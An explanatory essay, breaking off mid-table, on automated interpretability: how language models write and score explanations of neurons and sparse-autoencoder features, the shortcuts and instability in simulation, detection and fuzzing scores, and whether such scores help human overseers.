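# Do explanations that models can simulate mean anything to human overseers?

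## How a model scores an explanation of a neuron or feature

Automated interpretability uses language models to describe what the parts of a neural network respond to. One model looks at texts on which a part is active and writes a short explanation, for example "legal terms and court case references". Another model reads that explanation and predicts where the part will be active in new texts. The closer the predictions are to the part's actual activity, the higher the explanation's score.

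The method grew out of worries about AI safety. In 2023, OpenAI released explanations and scores for every neuron of a small language model. It did this because a model's outputs may not reveal whether the model relies on biased shortcuts or engages in deception, so researchers would like to examine its internals. This is difficult because there is so much to examine.

### Why people cannot explain every part by hand

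A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. A neuron is a single unit in one of those layers, and it produces one number for each token, called its activation. In their survey of the field, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) count a neuron as firing when its activation is positive. To find out what a neuron responds to, a researcher can run a lot of text through the model, collect the passages where the neuron fires most strongly, and look for what they have in common.

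That works for a handful of neurons but not for a whole model. GPT-2 XL, which is tiny by current standards at 1.5 billion parameters, has 48 layers with 6,400 such neurons each, or 307,200 in total. At ten minutes per neuron, one person working full time would need about 25 years to cover them all.

Many neurons also activate on inputs with no common theme. The AI company Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons. The network would then represent each concept as a direction, meaning a particular combination of activations across many neurons, and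 each neuron would take part in many concepts. If that is right, a single neuron is a poor unit to explain.

Hence the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small extra network that researchers train to recover those directions. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, give a simple version. Let **x** be the list of activations at one place in the subject model (the model whose insides are under study) for one token. The SAE computes

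$$\mathbf{c} = \mathrm{ReLU}(M\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \sum_i c_i\,\mathbf{f}_i$$

Here *M* and **b** are numbers that training adjusts, ReLU turns every negative value into zero, and the directions **f**ᵢ are the rows of *M*. Each *c*ᵢ is the strength with which direction *i* is active on this token. Training looks for the values of *M* and **b** that minimise

$$\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert \mathbf{c} \rVert_1$$

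The first term is the error in rebuilding **x** from the directions. The second is the sum of all the strengths times a constant α, and it pushes most of the strengths to zero. The result expresses the subject model's activations as a few active directions out of a very large set. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) used SAEs with as many as 262,000 directions, of which fewer than 60 were active on a given token.

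Each direction is a feature (some papers say "latent"). The method for explaining neurons and SAE directions is the same, so "feature" can refer to either.

SAEs give researchers better units than neurons, but many more of them to explain. Anthropic turned one layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. *DECODE* (2026) describes SAEs as the most widely adopted way of splitting a language model into interpretable units. It puts the typical size of an SAE today at 16,384 to 262,144 features and calls inspection by hand infeasible at that scale. A big model can have an SAE at every layer. The features also come unlabeled, because nothing in the training objective refers to meaning.

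### Explain, simulate, compare

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to explain neurons in GPT-2 XL, the subject model. GPT-4 served as both the explainer, which writes the explanation, and the simulator, which uses the explanation to predict the neuron's activations.

*The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes how the OpenAI team generated explanations for neurons in GPT-2 XL. The team ran 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each through the model and recorded how strongly every neuron fired on every token. For each neuron, they then picked the five excerpts containing its highest activations. GPT-4 received these as a list, with one token and its activation per line, and wrote a short description of what the neuron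 seemed to respond to. The activations in such lists are whole numbers from 0 to 10, so the explainer receives less precise values than the ones recorded.

The simulator then gets the explanation and a new set of excerpts with the activations left out, and it predicts a value for every token. It has no access to the neuron or the examples the explainer worked from, so the explanation is its only source of information about this particular neuron.

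The excerpts for this test are usually "top-and-random", a mix of excerpts on which the feature fires strongly and excerpts drawn at random. Most features fire rarely, so a small random sample will often contain no strong activation. Cunningham and colleagues, who extended the loop from neurons to SAE features, used five excerpts of each kind, or 640 tokens per feature. They said that random excerpts alone would be preferable with a large enough sample, but that theirs was too small.

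Last comes the comparison. The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the real activations and the predicted ones, taken over all tokens of all the test excerpts together. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, sets out the formula as OpenAI's released code applies it. With *a* for the real activation on token *t*, *p* for the predicted one, and a bar for the average over all tokens, it is

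$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(p_t - \bar p)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t (p_t - \bar p)^2}}$$

The value runs from −1 to 1, and a simulator that is guessing will land around 0.

In an invented example, a feature's real activations on the five tokens of "She met lawyers in court" are (0, 0, 8, 0, 2). From the explanation "words for legal professionals", the simulator predicts (0, 0, 10, 0, 0). Both lists average 2, and subtracting that average leaves (−2, −2, 6, −2, 0) for the real activations and (−2, −2, 8, −2, −2) for the predictions. The pairwise products of these two lists add up to 60. The squares of the first list add up to 48 and those of the second to 80, so the score is 60 divided by the square root of 48 × 80, or about 0.97.

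That is a very high score for an explanation that missed "court" entirely. Correlation gives most weight to the largest activations, and the simulator got the largest one right. If the simulator had predicted 10 for "court" and 0 for "lawyers", the score would have been exactly 0. The scale of the predictions doesn't affect the score, so a simulator that predicted 5 for "lawyers" instead of 10 would also score 0.97.

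Real scores tend to be lower. Cunningham and colleagues list the first five features from one layer of a small model, in the arbitrary order the SAE stored them. An explanation about the letter "W" and words beginning with it scored 0.55. One about parts of personal names, especially last names, scored 0.33, and "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19. An explanation about actions performed by a subject or object scored −0.11, slightly below the zero that a useless explanation would get.

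Bills and colleagues ran the loop on all 307,200 neurons. OpenAI reported that just over 1,000, about a third of one percent, had explanations that scored at least 0.8, and that the vast majority scored poorly. OpenAI took a score that high to mean that the explanation captures most of what the neuron does on the texts where it fires most strongly, but only "according to GPT-4". The qualifier matters because the score depends on that model's simulation. The team also had people judge explanations and tried a more compute-intensive "ablation" score, which puts the simulated activations back into the subject model and compares the outputs, but it mostly used the plain correlation.

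A score may be low because the explainer missed the pattern, because the simulator failed to apply a good description, or because the feature has no short description. The score alone doesn't show which cause applies. OpenAI raised scores by having GPT-4 think of possible counterexamples and revise its explanations based on how the neuron responded to them. Average scores also rose with more capable explainers. Scores fell as the subject model got larger, a drop that Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe as plummeting. As an indication of typical scores, they report an average of 0.147 for the neurons of one middle layer, on top-and-random texts.

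### Detection, fuzzing and what is standard now

Simulation is expensive because it needs a prediction for every token. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost about $200,000 with earlier methods and $1,300 with its own pipeline running on Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. Paulo and colleagues, most of them at EleutherAI, introduced several cheaper scores, two of which, detection and fuzzing, became popular. The team estimated that scoring 100,000 features with the larger Llama model would cost $588 with detection, $676 with fuzzing, $3,600 with the cheaper form of simulation, and $18,700 with the form that doesn't need access to a model's internal probabilities.

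They also argued on principle that an explanation should work as a yes-or-no classifier. An SAE feature fires on less than 0.01% of the texts that matter for judging it, so knowing whether it is active is more useful than knowing whether its activation is 6 or 7.

In detection, the scorer (the general name for the model that predicts a feature's behaviour from an explanation) sees a whole passage with nothing marked and answers whether the feature fires anywhere in it. Paulo and colleagues give the example of a feature for positions in American football, particularly the tight end. Given that explanation, the scorer should answer yes for a sentence about the Patriots tight end Rob Gronkowski and no for a phrase about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*.

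Fuzzing works on single tokens. The scorer sees a passage with some tokens marked and judges whether the feature fires on the marked tokens. With the same football explanation, the scorer should answer no for a sentence about offensive line coaches with only the word "about" marked, even though the sentence is on topic. An explanation that names the right words but the wrong kind of context can do well at fuzzing and worse at detection, which is one reason Paulo and colleagues recommend running both.

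Chen turns the scorer's answers into a number using balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of active items to which the scorer said yes and the share of inactive items to which it said no. A scorer that recognises 45 of 50 active passages and rejects 40 of 50 inactive ones gets (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.85. Saying yes to everything gives 0.5. Others report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the scorer rates a randomly chosen active passage above a randomly chosen inactive one. Guessing gives 0.5 on this measure too. A detection score of 0.6 is therefore weak, even though 0.6 would be a fairly good simulation score.

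By 2025 and 2026 the loop had become routine. Feldhus and Kopf call predictive simulation the most widespread kind of automated evaluation and list eleven studies that use the simulator's correlation. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues write in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) that the explain-and-score pipeline underlies most current evaluations of SAE interpretability. Researchers use the scores to rank SAE designs as well as to judge single explanations.

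The results of the original set-up, which paired GPT-4 with the neurons of GPT-2 XL, are still available as a public data set. A present-day set-up looks more like the one in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), where two open models, one from the Qwen family and one from Mistral, each write one-sentence descriptions of SAE features and test the other's by detection. The test uses up to 50 passages on which the feature fires and 50 random ones on which it doesn't. A harder version replaces the random passages with ones on which a similar feature fires, so a vague description is less likely to score well.

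SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for SAEs, also uses a form of detection. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes how the scorer receives the explanation and 14 held-out snippets of 21 tokens each, then lists the snippets on which it predicts the feature will fire. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features and their explanations, stores fuzzing results.

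The explainer's prompts have changed too. Lee and colleagues replaced the token-by-token lists with ordinary text followed by a list of the most active tokens, which cut the average prompt from 2,338 tokens to 959. Paulo and colleagues show the explainer 40 short examples with the active tokens highlighted, drawn from the whole range of activation strengths. They found that using only the top examples tends to produce crisp explanations that fit the strongest activations but miss the rest.

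### From a good score to words a person can rely on

Simulation, detection and fuzzing all measure whether a model can predict a feature's activations from its explanation. They don't measure what an overseer, meaning a person who must judge, predict or correct an AI system's behaviour, should conclude when the feature fires. For example, if a feature explained as "statements the speaker knows to be false" fires while a model is answering a customer, the overseer needs to know whether to treat the answer as a lie, even if the explanation has a score of 0.9.

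To get from the 0.9 to a yes takes five premises. Each is necessary if the score is to be the reason for relying on the words. (An explanation with a poor score might still help somebody, but then the score would have nothing to do with it.)

1. **The score depends on the explanation.** The scorer has more in front of it than the explanation. It has the test texts, in fuzzing it has the marks, and it comes with its own sense of which words tend to set features off. If it could have reached 0.9 from those alone, with any other sentence in the explanation's place, then the number describes the test, and the overseer is holding a sentence that nobody has checked.

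2. **The explanation holds beyond the test texts.** A score rests on ten excerpts, or perhaps a hundred short passages, and the customer's conversation is in none of them. If the false statements in the test all happened to come from courtroom scenes, a feature for courtroom scenes would have passed. OpenAI warned of this from the start: its explanations describe a correlation, so even one with a high score could do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text.

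3. **A person takes from the words what the scorer takes.** The calculation has no person in it. It measures how well one particular reader, a model, did with the words. That reader might take "statements the speaker knows to be false" to cover fiction and sarcasm, and if the feature fires on those as well, its predictions will be right. An overseer who reads the same phrase as "lies" will expect something different, and the 0.9 was never a measure of that expectation.

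4. **The explanation says what the feature does in the model.** The scores concern when a feature fires. They leave open what follows inside the subject model when it does. OpenAI's example is a neuron that fires on full stops: it might signal that the next word should begin with a capital, or it might be keeping count of sentences. Both neurons would get the same explanation and the same score. A feature that fires on false statements could likewise help the model produce them, or help it recognise them in what a customer has written, and an overseer who is thinking of switching the feature off needs to know which.

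5. **Having the explanation improves the person's oversight.** An explanation could pass on every other count and change nothing. The overseer may have been able to spot the false answer just by reading it, or may have several hundred other explanations on the screen, or may come to trust the label so much that they stop checking the answers themselves. To find out, someone has to give overseers a task they actually face, with the explanation and without it, and see who does better.

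## Whether a high score shows that the explanation was read

There are two ways to check the first premise, that a score depends on the explanation. One is to give the scorer another feature's explanation, a control known as a shuffled explanation. If the score stays high, the scorer wasn't relying on what the explanation said. The other is to remove the explanation and see how well a mechanical rule scores on the same test. Chen calls a rule explanation-free if it ignores the text as well as the explanation and relies only on how a test item was built: the positions of the tokens, which tokens are marked, and which excerpt each token belongs to.

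Chen's standard combines the two checks. A score counts as evidence about an explanation only if it is higher than any explanation-free rule gets on the same items, and if shuffling the explanation lowers it to the best such rule's score or below. In practice, the score is compared with a list of rules, since nobody can try them all. A scorer can pass one check and fail the other, because shuffling tests whether the scorer used the words, while the comparison with rules tests whether the items made the words necessary.

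When Paulo and colleagues introduced detection and fuzzing, they ran an early shuffling control, with good results. Random explanations got a median score of 0.51 on both tests, while real explanations got about 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. The scorer, Llama 3.1 70B, did hardly better than guessing when it was given a random explanation.

### Shortcuts in the test items

Chen looked at the 1,001 fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia stores for 500 randomly chosen SAE features of GPT-2 small. All but one were by Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 70B. A typical run has 20 passages on which the feature fires and 5 on which it doesn't.

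The pipeline cuts each active passage to a window of 17 tokens around the feature's strongest activation, so in 91.3% of them the peak is on the ninth token, the centre. It then marks every token whose activation is at least 0.3 times the peak, which nearly always includes the centre token. Inactive passages have no activations, so the code marks positions at random. But it restarts its random number generator from the same seed each time, so the marks fall in the same positions in passage after passage, and almost never on the centre.

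Anyone can therefore pass this test without seeing the explanation, by answering yes whenever the ninth token carries a mark. That rule reaches a balanced accuracy of 0.979. The model scorers averaged 0.838 on the same runs (0.864 for Gemini and 0.812 for Llama).

The 0.979 depends on a reconstruction, because Neuronpedia keeps the texts, the activations and the scorers' verdicts, but not the marks. Chen rebuilt the marks from the pipeline's code and had to infer which version had produced them. If the marks on inactive passages fell at random positions, the rule would score 0.880. Inactive passages have 3.6 marks on average, spread over 17 tokens, so about one in five would have a mark on the centre by accident, and the rule would get those wrong. Its average would still be above the scorers' 0.838, but it would beat them on only 523 of the 1,001 runs, which could easily be chance (p = 0.16).

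The number of marks also reveals which passages are active, whatever the seed. Active passages carry 1.9 marks on average and inactive ones carry 3.6, and a rule that uses only the count reaches 0.969. The rule needs to know how many marks the inactive passages have, which the scorer isn't told. It measures how much the data reveal and doesn't explain how the scorers work.

Other pipelines have other shortcuts. Neuronpedia's newer runs on Gemma 2 2B use 127-token windows in which the peak can fall anywhere, and there the centre rule drops to 0.552. Counting marks still scores 0.981, against 0.794 for the model scorers, though on only 27 runs of 12 features. EleutherAI's current code no longer centres its windows by default, but it puts a mark on one particular slot in every inactive passage. On items that Chen built with that code, answering yes when the slot has no mark scores 0.978. The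 code also uses the same seed to draw the explainer's examples and the test examples, so the explainer had already seen 10 of the 50 active test passages for each feature. SAEBench avoids the problem with marks because the passages in its detection test have none.

A predictor can also score well on simulation without reading the explanation. On Neuronpedia's centred windows, predicting 1 for the ninth token and 0 for the rest gives an average correlation of 0.732, far above the scores of most real explanations. OpenAI's neuron data lists the five top-activating excerpts first for every neuron. For 400 of those neurons, Chen predicted activity on every token of the first five excerpts and none on the others. This scored 0.227, compared with an average of 0.160 for GPT-4's published simulations.

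It is easy to read too much into that comparison, since Chen came up with the rule after looking at the data, and GPT-4 can't have exploited the order of the excerpts because it never saw it. The result still matters because the simulation score pools all tokens, which rewards a simulator for telling lively excerpts from quiet ones as well as for finding the right tokens inside an excerpt. Sorting the excerpts, without singling out any tokens within them, is enough to score 0.227.

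### What scorers do without the shortcuts

To check whether scorers used the centre mark as a shortcut, Chen looked for stored items on which it pointed to the wrong answer, and found 16 among 50 features for each of three scorers. Eleven were active passages with no mark on the centre, and the scorers correctly accepted 9, 9 and 10 of them. The other 5 were inactive passages with a centre mark, and every scorer rejected all 5. The scorers therefore don't seem to have followed the centre mark, though 16 items is a small sample. It is less clear whether they used the number of marks. They did somewhat better on features where the counting rule also did better, which could mean that they used the count or simply that some features are easier.

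In the control run by Paulo and colleagues, the fuzzing score fell to 0.51 when the explanation was random. The score would not have fallen if the scorer had relied only on the marks in the text.

For a cleaner test, Chen built new items from 64-token windows of ordinary web text for 49 features. Each feature normally had ten windows, five with an activation at a random position and five picked at random. Predicting the centre token, which had worked well on the centred windows, now gave a correlation of 0.003. The best fixed position Chen could find for all features together gave 0.015.

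The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among set answers instead of writing text. It scored 0.331 on these windows with the real explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones. The real explanation did better for 46 of the 49 features. Jev also beat two rules that were given information it lacked. One used the best position for each feature (0.171), and the other used each window's average activation (0.166). Most of Jev's score, 0.285 of the 0.331, came from finding the right tokens within a window.

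This result supports the first premise about as clearly as any result could. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, also read the explanations. On the same windows, using OpenAI's original simulation method, it scored 0.194 with the real explanations and 0.019 with shuffled ones. Its result is weaker support than Jev's because Llama did no better than the rule that knew each feature's best position.

A score may depend on the explanation even when it is lower than a simple rule's. On OpenAI's 400 neurons, Jev scored 0.197 using explanations written by GPT-4, while a rule based on the order of the excerpts scored 0.227. Shuffling the explanations lowered Jev's score to 0.017, so nearly all of the original score came from what the explanations said. The 0.197 alone could not have shown this. The shuffled control is therefore the more direct evidence for the first premise, and it takes only one more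 round of scoring.

Researchers often use scores to compare features, and that comparison would not change if the shortcuts raised every score by the same amount. Chen checked whether the shortcuts affected the ranking, using a decision rule written down in advance. Across the 49 features, Jev's scores on the centred windows and on the natural ones had a Spearman correlation of 0.732 (1 would mean that both sets put the features in exactly the same order). The scores on centred windows also correlated with how well the centre rule did, but less strongly, at 0.512. Chen concluded that the confound is present and that harm to the ranking is "not shown".

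The careful wording is justified because the decision rule would have missed a milder reshuffling. When Chen tried the same rule on invented rankings, it didn't reliably detect harm until the shape of the windows made up well over half of the mix. The scores themselves did differ, with Jev averaging 0.478 on the centred windows and 0.331 on the natural ones, and 44 of the 49 features scoring lower on the natural windows. Some of that gap may arise because the natural windows are longer and contain a larger share of random text.

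The shortcuts are more of a danger when people train a scorer on such data than when they use a general-purpose language model, because the training rewards the scorer for learning where Neuronpedia crops its windows. Chen trained a small model to predict, from an explanation and a centred window, which tokens fire. On features it hadn't seen, it scored 0.526. An identical model trained without explanations scored 0.438, or 83% as much. On natural windows, the score of the model trained with explanations fell to 0.193.

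### How much of the explanation the score depends on

A shuffled explanation is usually very wrong, so it is easy to outscore. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature whose explanation, about web addresses that contain query parameters and request specific data, has a fuzzing score of 0.97. In the fuzzing test, the scorer mostly had to tell marked links from marked text that wasn't a link. The word "URLs" would have been enough for that, so the score depends on very little of the explanation. Simulation requires the scorer to decide where in the address the feature fires, and the simulation score was only 0.19.

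Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested more systematically whether scores react when an explanation gets worse. They used neurons with known or well-matched concepts, and human or dataset labels marking which inputs contain the concept. In one test they deleted half of the labels at random, and in another they added enough false ones to double the total. A usable score should drop in both tests, so they counted the neurons for which it fell by more than 0.001.

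Correlation computed on a uniform sample of inputs fell for over 99% of neurons, both when labels were missing and when there were twice as many as there should be. With top-and-random sampling, the usual choice for simulation, it fell for 88% of neurons when labels were missing and only 60% when there were extra labels. Balanced accuracy fell for almost all neurons when labels were missing but for only 54% when there were extra labels. Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that nobody should rely on top-and-random correlation or balanced accuracy alone.

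This is because most features are rare. Suppose a feature fires on 100 out of 100,000 inputs, and an explanation fits those 100 plus another 100 where the feature is inactive. Half of the activations it predicts are wrong. But the 100 mistakes are spread over 99,900 inactive inputs, so balanced accuracy only drops from 1 to 0.9995. A test with 50 random inactive passages would include one of the mistakes about one time in twenty.

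An explanation can also be accurate and still fail to single out its feature. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, counted how often that happens in a public collection of 722 SAE features labelled by human experts. The features had only 235 different labels, and 82.1% shared theirs with at least one other feature. The label "plural nouns" covered 101 features across two models and many layers. If two features with the same label also fire on the same test texts, they must get the same score, so a high score can't show which of the two the label is about.

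Shuffling won't always reveal this. For a "plural nouns" feature in McCann's collection, a randomly chosen replacement label would be "plural nouns" again about 14% of the time, and often something close, like "plural animate nouns". McCann proposes a harder test. The scorer would get texts on which the feature fires but a similar one doesn't, and texts on which the reverse is true, and would use the explanation to tell them apart. A label that fits both features equally well would score about 0.5. Nobody, including McCann, has reported results for this test yet.

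The 82.1% is probably too high as an estimate for machine-written explanations. The labels average three words and many of the features concern grammatical number, which makes duplicates likely. McCann expects automated explanations to be at least as repetitive, but they are often a full sentence long, so exact duplicates should be rarer. How much a shared label matters also depends on the overseer's purpose. An overseer who sees a "plural nouns" feature activate can accept the label without knowing which of the 101 features it was, but one who wants to switch a feature off needs to know exactly which one.

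### Whether the same feature gets the same score twice

The results so far are mostly averages over many features, but an overseer will often be looking at a single explanation and its score. Van der Ben and colleagues studied how much that score changes when the feature stays the same. They rescored a few hundred SAE features in two models, Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B, varying one thing each time: the examples drawn, the source of the text, the explainer, or the wording of the explanation. They used simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity scores. Purity measures whether the texts with the highest activations are the ones that express the explanation's concept.

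Their main measure is the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. A value of 1 means each feature gets the same score on every run, while 0 means a feature's score on one run doesn't help predict its score on the next. Estimates can fall slightly below 0. Van der Ben and colleagues count values under 0.5 as poor and values of 0.75 or above as good.

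| Score | New examples: Pythia | New examples: Apertus | New wording: Pythia | New wording: Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | −0.021 | −0.049 | 0.860 | 0.930 |
| Detection | 0.178 | 0.071 | 0.824 | 0.926 |
| Fuzzing | 0.349 | 0.162 | 0.240 | 0.267 |
| Purity | −0.010 | −0.078 | 0.650 | 0.849 |

These coefficients measure reliability (whether repeating a measurement gives the same result), not validity (whether it measures the right thing). A bathroom scale that always shows three kilos too many is reliable but not valid. The same is true of the rule about the ninth token, which would give nearly the same result on every run even though that result has nothing to do with the explanation. But a measurement has to be reliable to be valid, so if a feature's score varies widely from one draw to the next, it can't be a good measure of that feature's explanation.

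The high values for new wording are only weak support for the first premise on their own. They suggest that simulation and detection respond to what an explanation means and not to how it is phrased, but a scorer that ignored the explanation would also give every paraphrase the same score. The shuffled controls rule that out, and the two results together make a fairly good case. However, as van der Ben and colleagues point out, Gemini Flash both wrote the paraphrases and did the scoring, so it may have found its own rewordings unusually easy to follow.

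The values near zero also need careful interpretation. In each new draw, the explainer received ten different passages from the feature's top 100, so the explanation changed along with the examples. On Pythia, the average simulation score over all features swung from 0.52 in one draw to −0.12 in another. With some 240 features in the average, random variation in individual features should mostly cancel out, so something must have shifted the whole batch at once. The published simulation prompt also produces one number per text, where OpenAI's method produces one per token, which leaves far fewer values to correlate. The near-zero coefficient for simulation may therefore be partly due to this set-up. Fuzzing's average scores on Pythia were barely above guessing, between 0.53 and 0.57, and when features hardly differ in their scores, even a little noise will lower the coefficient.

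The instability is still hard to dismiss, because detection also did poorly with new examples, and its averages have no such problem. The ten features with the best detection scores in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as two random sets of ten would. Choosing features to monitor from the top of such a list would be close to choosing them at random.

Readers also can't tell from an explanation's wording how well it will score in simulation. For one Pythia feature, number 2208, five draws produced almost identical explanations. The detection score was 0.65 every time, but the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73.

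## Whether the explanation holds beyond the examples it was tested on

An explanation can fail on new texts because it is too broad, covering texts on which the feature doesn't fire, or too narrow, leaving out texts on which it does. Many explanations are both.

Suppose an overseer uses the feature explained as "statements the speaker knows to be false" as an alarm. If the feature fires only on lies told in courtroom scenes, the explanation is too broad. A customer can get a false answer without setting off the alarm, and the overseer will wrongly conclude that the answer was honest. If the feature also fires on football results, the explanation is too narrow, and the overseer will mistake a true answer about last night's match for a lie. False alarms are easier to discover because an overseer who reads the flagged answers will see that some are true, while nothing draws attention to the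 lies the feature missed.

### How the best-scoring explanations did on new texts

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) looked for both errors in OpenAI's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons. They randomly sampled 300 explanations with a simulation score of at least 0.8, which made them the best the method had produced by its own measure. They counted about 1,700 explanations that scored this high, though OpenAI's announcement had put the number at just over 1,000.

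To see whether an explanation was too broad, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit it and put each one in a sentence, then checked whether the neuron fired on that word or phrase. To see whether it was too narrow, they searched a large corpus for phrases that made the neuron fire and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each phrase fit the explanation. They also checked the test sentences by hand, found over 95% of them valid, and left out the wrong and ambiguous ones.

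Precision here is the share of phrases fitting the explanation on which the neuron fired, and it averaged 0.64. Recall is the share of phrases activating the neuron that fit the explanation, and it averaged 0.50. The F1 score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The explanations' F1 scores averaged 0.56. F1 fell to zero when Huang and colleagues paired explanations with random neurons, so the explanations contain some information about their neurons. But an overseer using one of these neurons to detect what its explanation describes would have missed about a third of the relevant phrases in the test, and half of the phrases that activated the neuron would have been about something else.

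For example, the neuron explained as "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. The neuron explained as "color-related words" fired on "violet" and "pink" but not on "magenta", and it also fired in a sentence about a woman opening a bakery.

Any activation above zero counted as firing. This probably lowers recall, because OpenAI's explainer saw only excerpts with the strongest activations and could not describe the weaker ones. It can only raise precision, because even a barely active neuron counts as a success, so the precision of 0.64 is, if anything, too high.

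Among these 300 explanations, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the simulation score. A higher score was therefore no sign of a better explanation, and an overseer gains nothing by preferring one that scores 0.95 to one that scores 0.85. The score may still be useful over its whole range, since all 300 explanations scored between 0.8 and 1, and a correlation is usually weaker when one of the two quantities hardly varies.

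A concept might also be spread over several neurons, in which case testing them one at a time would be unfair. Huang and colleagues therefore trained a simple classifier on the 16 neurons whose explanations were most similar to the one under test. F1 rose to 0.73, but a classifier trained on 16 random neurons reached 0.69, so the explanations contributed little to the improvement.

### Why the score missed the errors

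Huang and colleagues show with an example how a bad explanation can get a perfect score. A neuron fires only on "2000", and its explanation is "2000 and 2001". On a test with equal numbers of both years, precision would be 0.5. The five top excerpts in the simulation test all contain "2000", so the explanation gets them right. The error only shows if one of the five random excerpts happens to contain "2001". If a share *n* of all texts contains it, the chance of that is

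$$1 - (1 - n)^5 \approx 5n$$

If *n* is 0.1%, five random texts expose the error about 0.5% of the time. A 50% chance of finding it would require nearly 700.

Random texts are just as bad at exposing an explanation that is too narrow. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes a hypothetical feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. A random test set will probably contain neither. An explanation that covers only Socrates would then correctly predict no activity on every text in the set. Adding the excerpts that activate the feature most won't expose the gap if the strongest activations are all on Socrates.

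The explainer has the same problem as the test, because it also works from top examples. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, had already shown how misleading these can be. They looked at the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, an early language model. In a collection of Quora questions, the top sentences asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they began with a date and reported an event. In novels, they described characters taking things out of briefcases, pockets and coats. Anyone who used only one collection would have had a clear and confident explanation of the neuron that didn't fit the top sentences from the other two.

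Two annotators judged sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets were a neuron's top ten and which were random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the top tens, but in only 14% of the random sets. On average, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns across four collections of text. Random directions, which mix the activations of all neurons in arbitrary proportions, had a pattern in 82% of their top tens. A clear pattern in a unit's top examples is therefore weak evidence that the unit represents anything.

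Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences at the far end of any direction are likely to resemble each other. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region, so a different group of sentences is at the far end for each collection. The annotators contributed too, since some found patterns far more readily than others.

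Some patterns also didn't depend on the collection. Within one collection, about a quarter of word-neuron pairs showed a steady trend, with the word becoming more or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose. Chance would give 1.7%. The trend held across all four collections for 1.9% of pairs, which is few, but far more than chance would produce across all four. The neurons had some meaning, but the top ten sentences were a poor guide to it. SAE features should be less prone to this problem because they tend to mix fewer concepts.

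### Which measures can detect the errors

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures of explanation quality by removing labels, to imitate explanations that are too narrow, and adding labels, to imitate ones that are too broad. They ran the tests on real neurons and on idealised ones that match a concept perfectly. A measure passed if its score dropped for more than 90% of neurons in every version of the tests.

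Five measures passed: correlation on a uniform sample, cosine similarity, F1, the area under the precision-recall curve, and intersection over union (IoU). IoU is the number of inputs that both fit the explanation and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do either or both. In one example, a neuron fires on pets, and the inputs are six pictures, of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Recall is 1 for both "pet" and "animal", and precision is 1 for both "pet" and "dog". IoU is 1 only for "pet", with 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal".

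Some very common measures failed. Showing people a neuron's top examples and asking whether the explanation fits them measures only recall, which never fell when the labels became too broad. AUC, which some researchers use for detection scores, fell for only 59% of neurons in that test. Top-and-random correlation has the same bias because half its sample is top examples. Oikarinen and colleagues say this explains the gap that Huang and colleagues found between simulation scores and F1.

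They also tested how well each measure ranked correct explanations above incorrect ones, using neurons whose correct concept they knew. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0, uniform correlation scored 0.88 and top-and-random correlation scored 0.66. So the formula for the simulation score is good, and the problem comes from the choice of texts.

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, use several scores together, which makes it easier to see what is wrong with an explanation. For clarity, a model writes texts based on the explanation, and the score shows whether they activate the feature more than random texts do. For responsiveness, a model rates natural texts for whether they express the concept, and the score shows whether the ones that do have stronger activations. Purity uses the same ratings to check whether the strongest activations occur only on the concept.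 (A fourth score, faithfulness, concerns the feature's effect on the model's output.) They give four examples of what can go wrong:

| What the feature responds to | Problem with the explanation | Scores that are low |
|---|---|---|
| The phrase "under someone's belt" | It only mentions "belt" | Clarity |
| "Each", and many unrelated words | It doesn't cover the other words | Clarity, purity |
| Several unrelated concepts | It only covers the main one | Purity |
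| Something narrower than the explanation | It is too broad | Responsiveness, purity |

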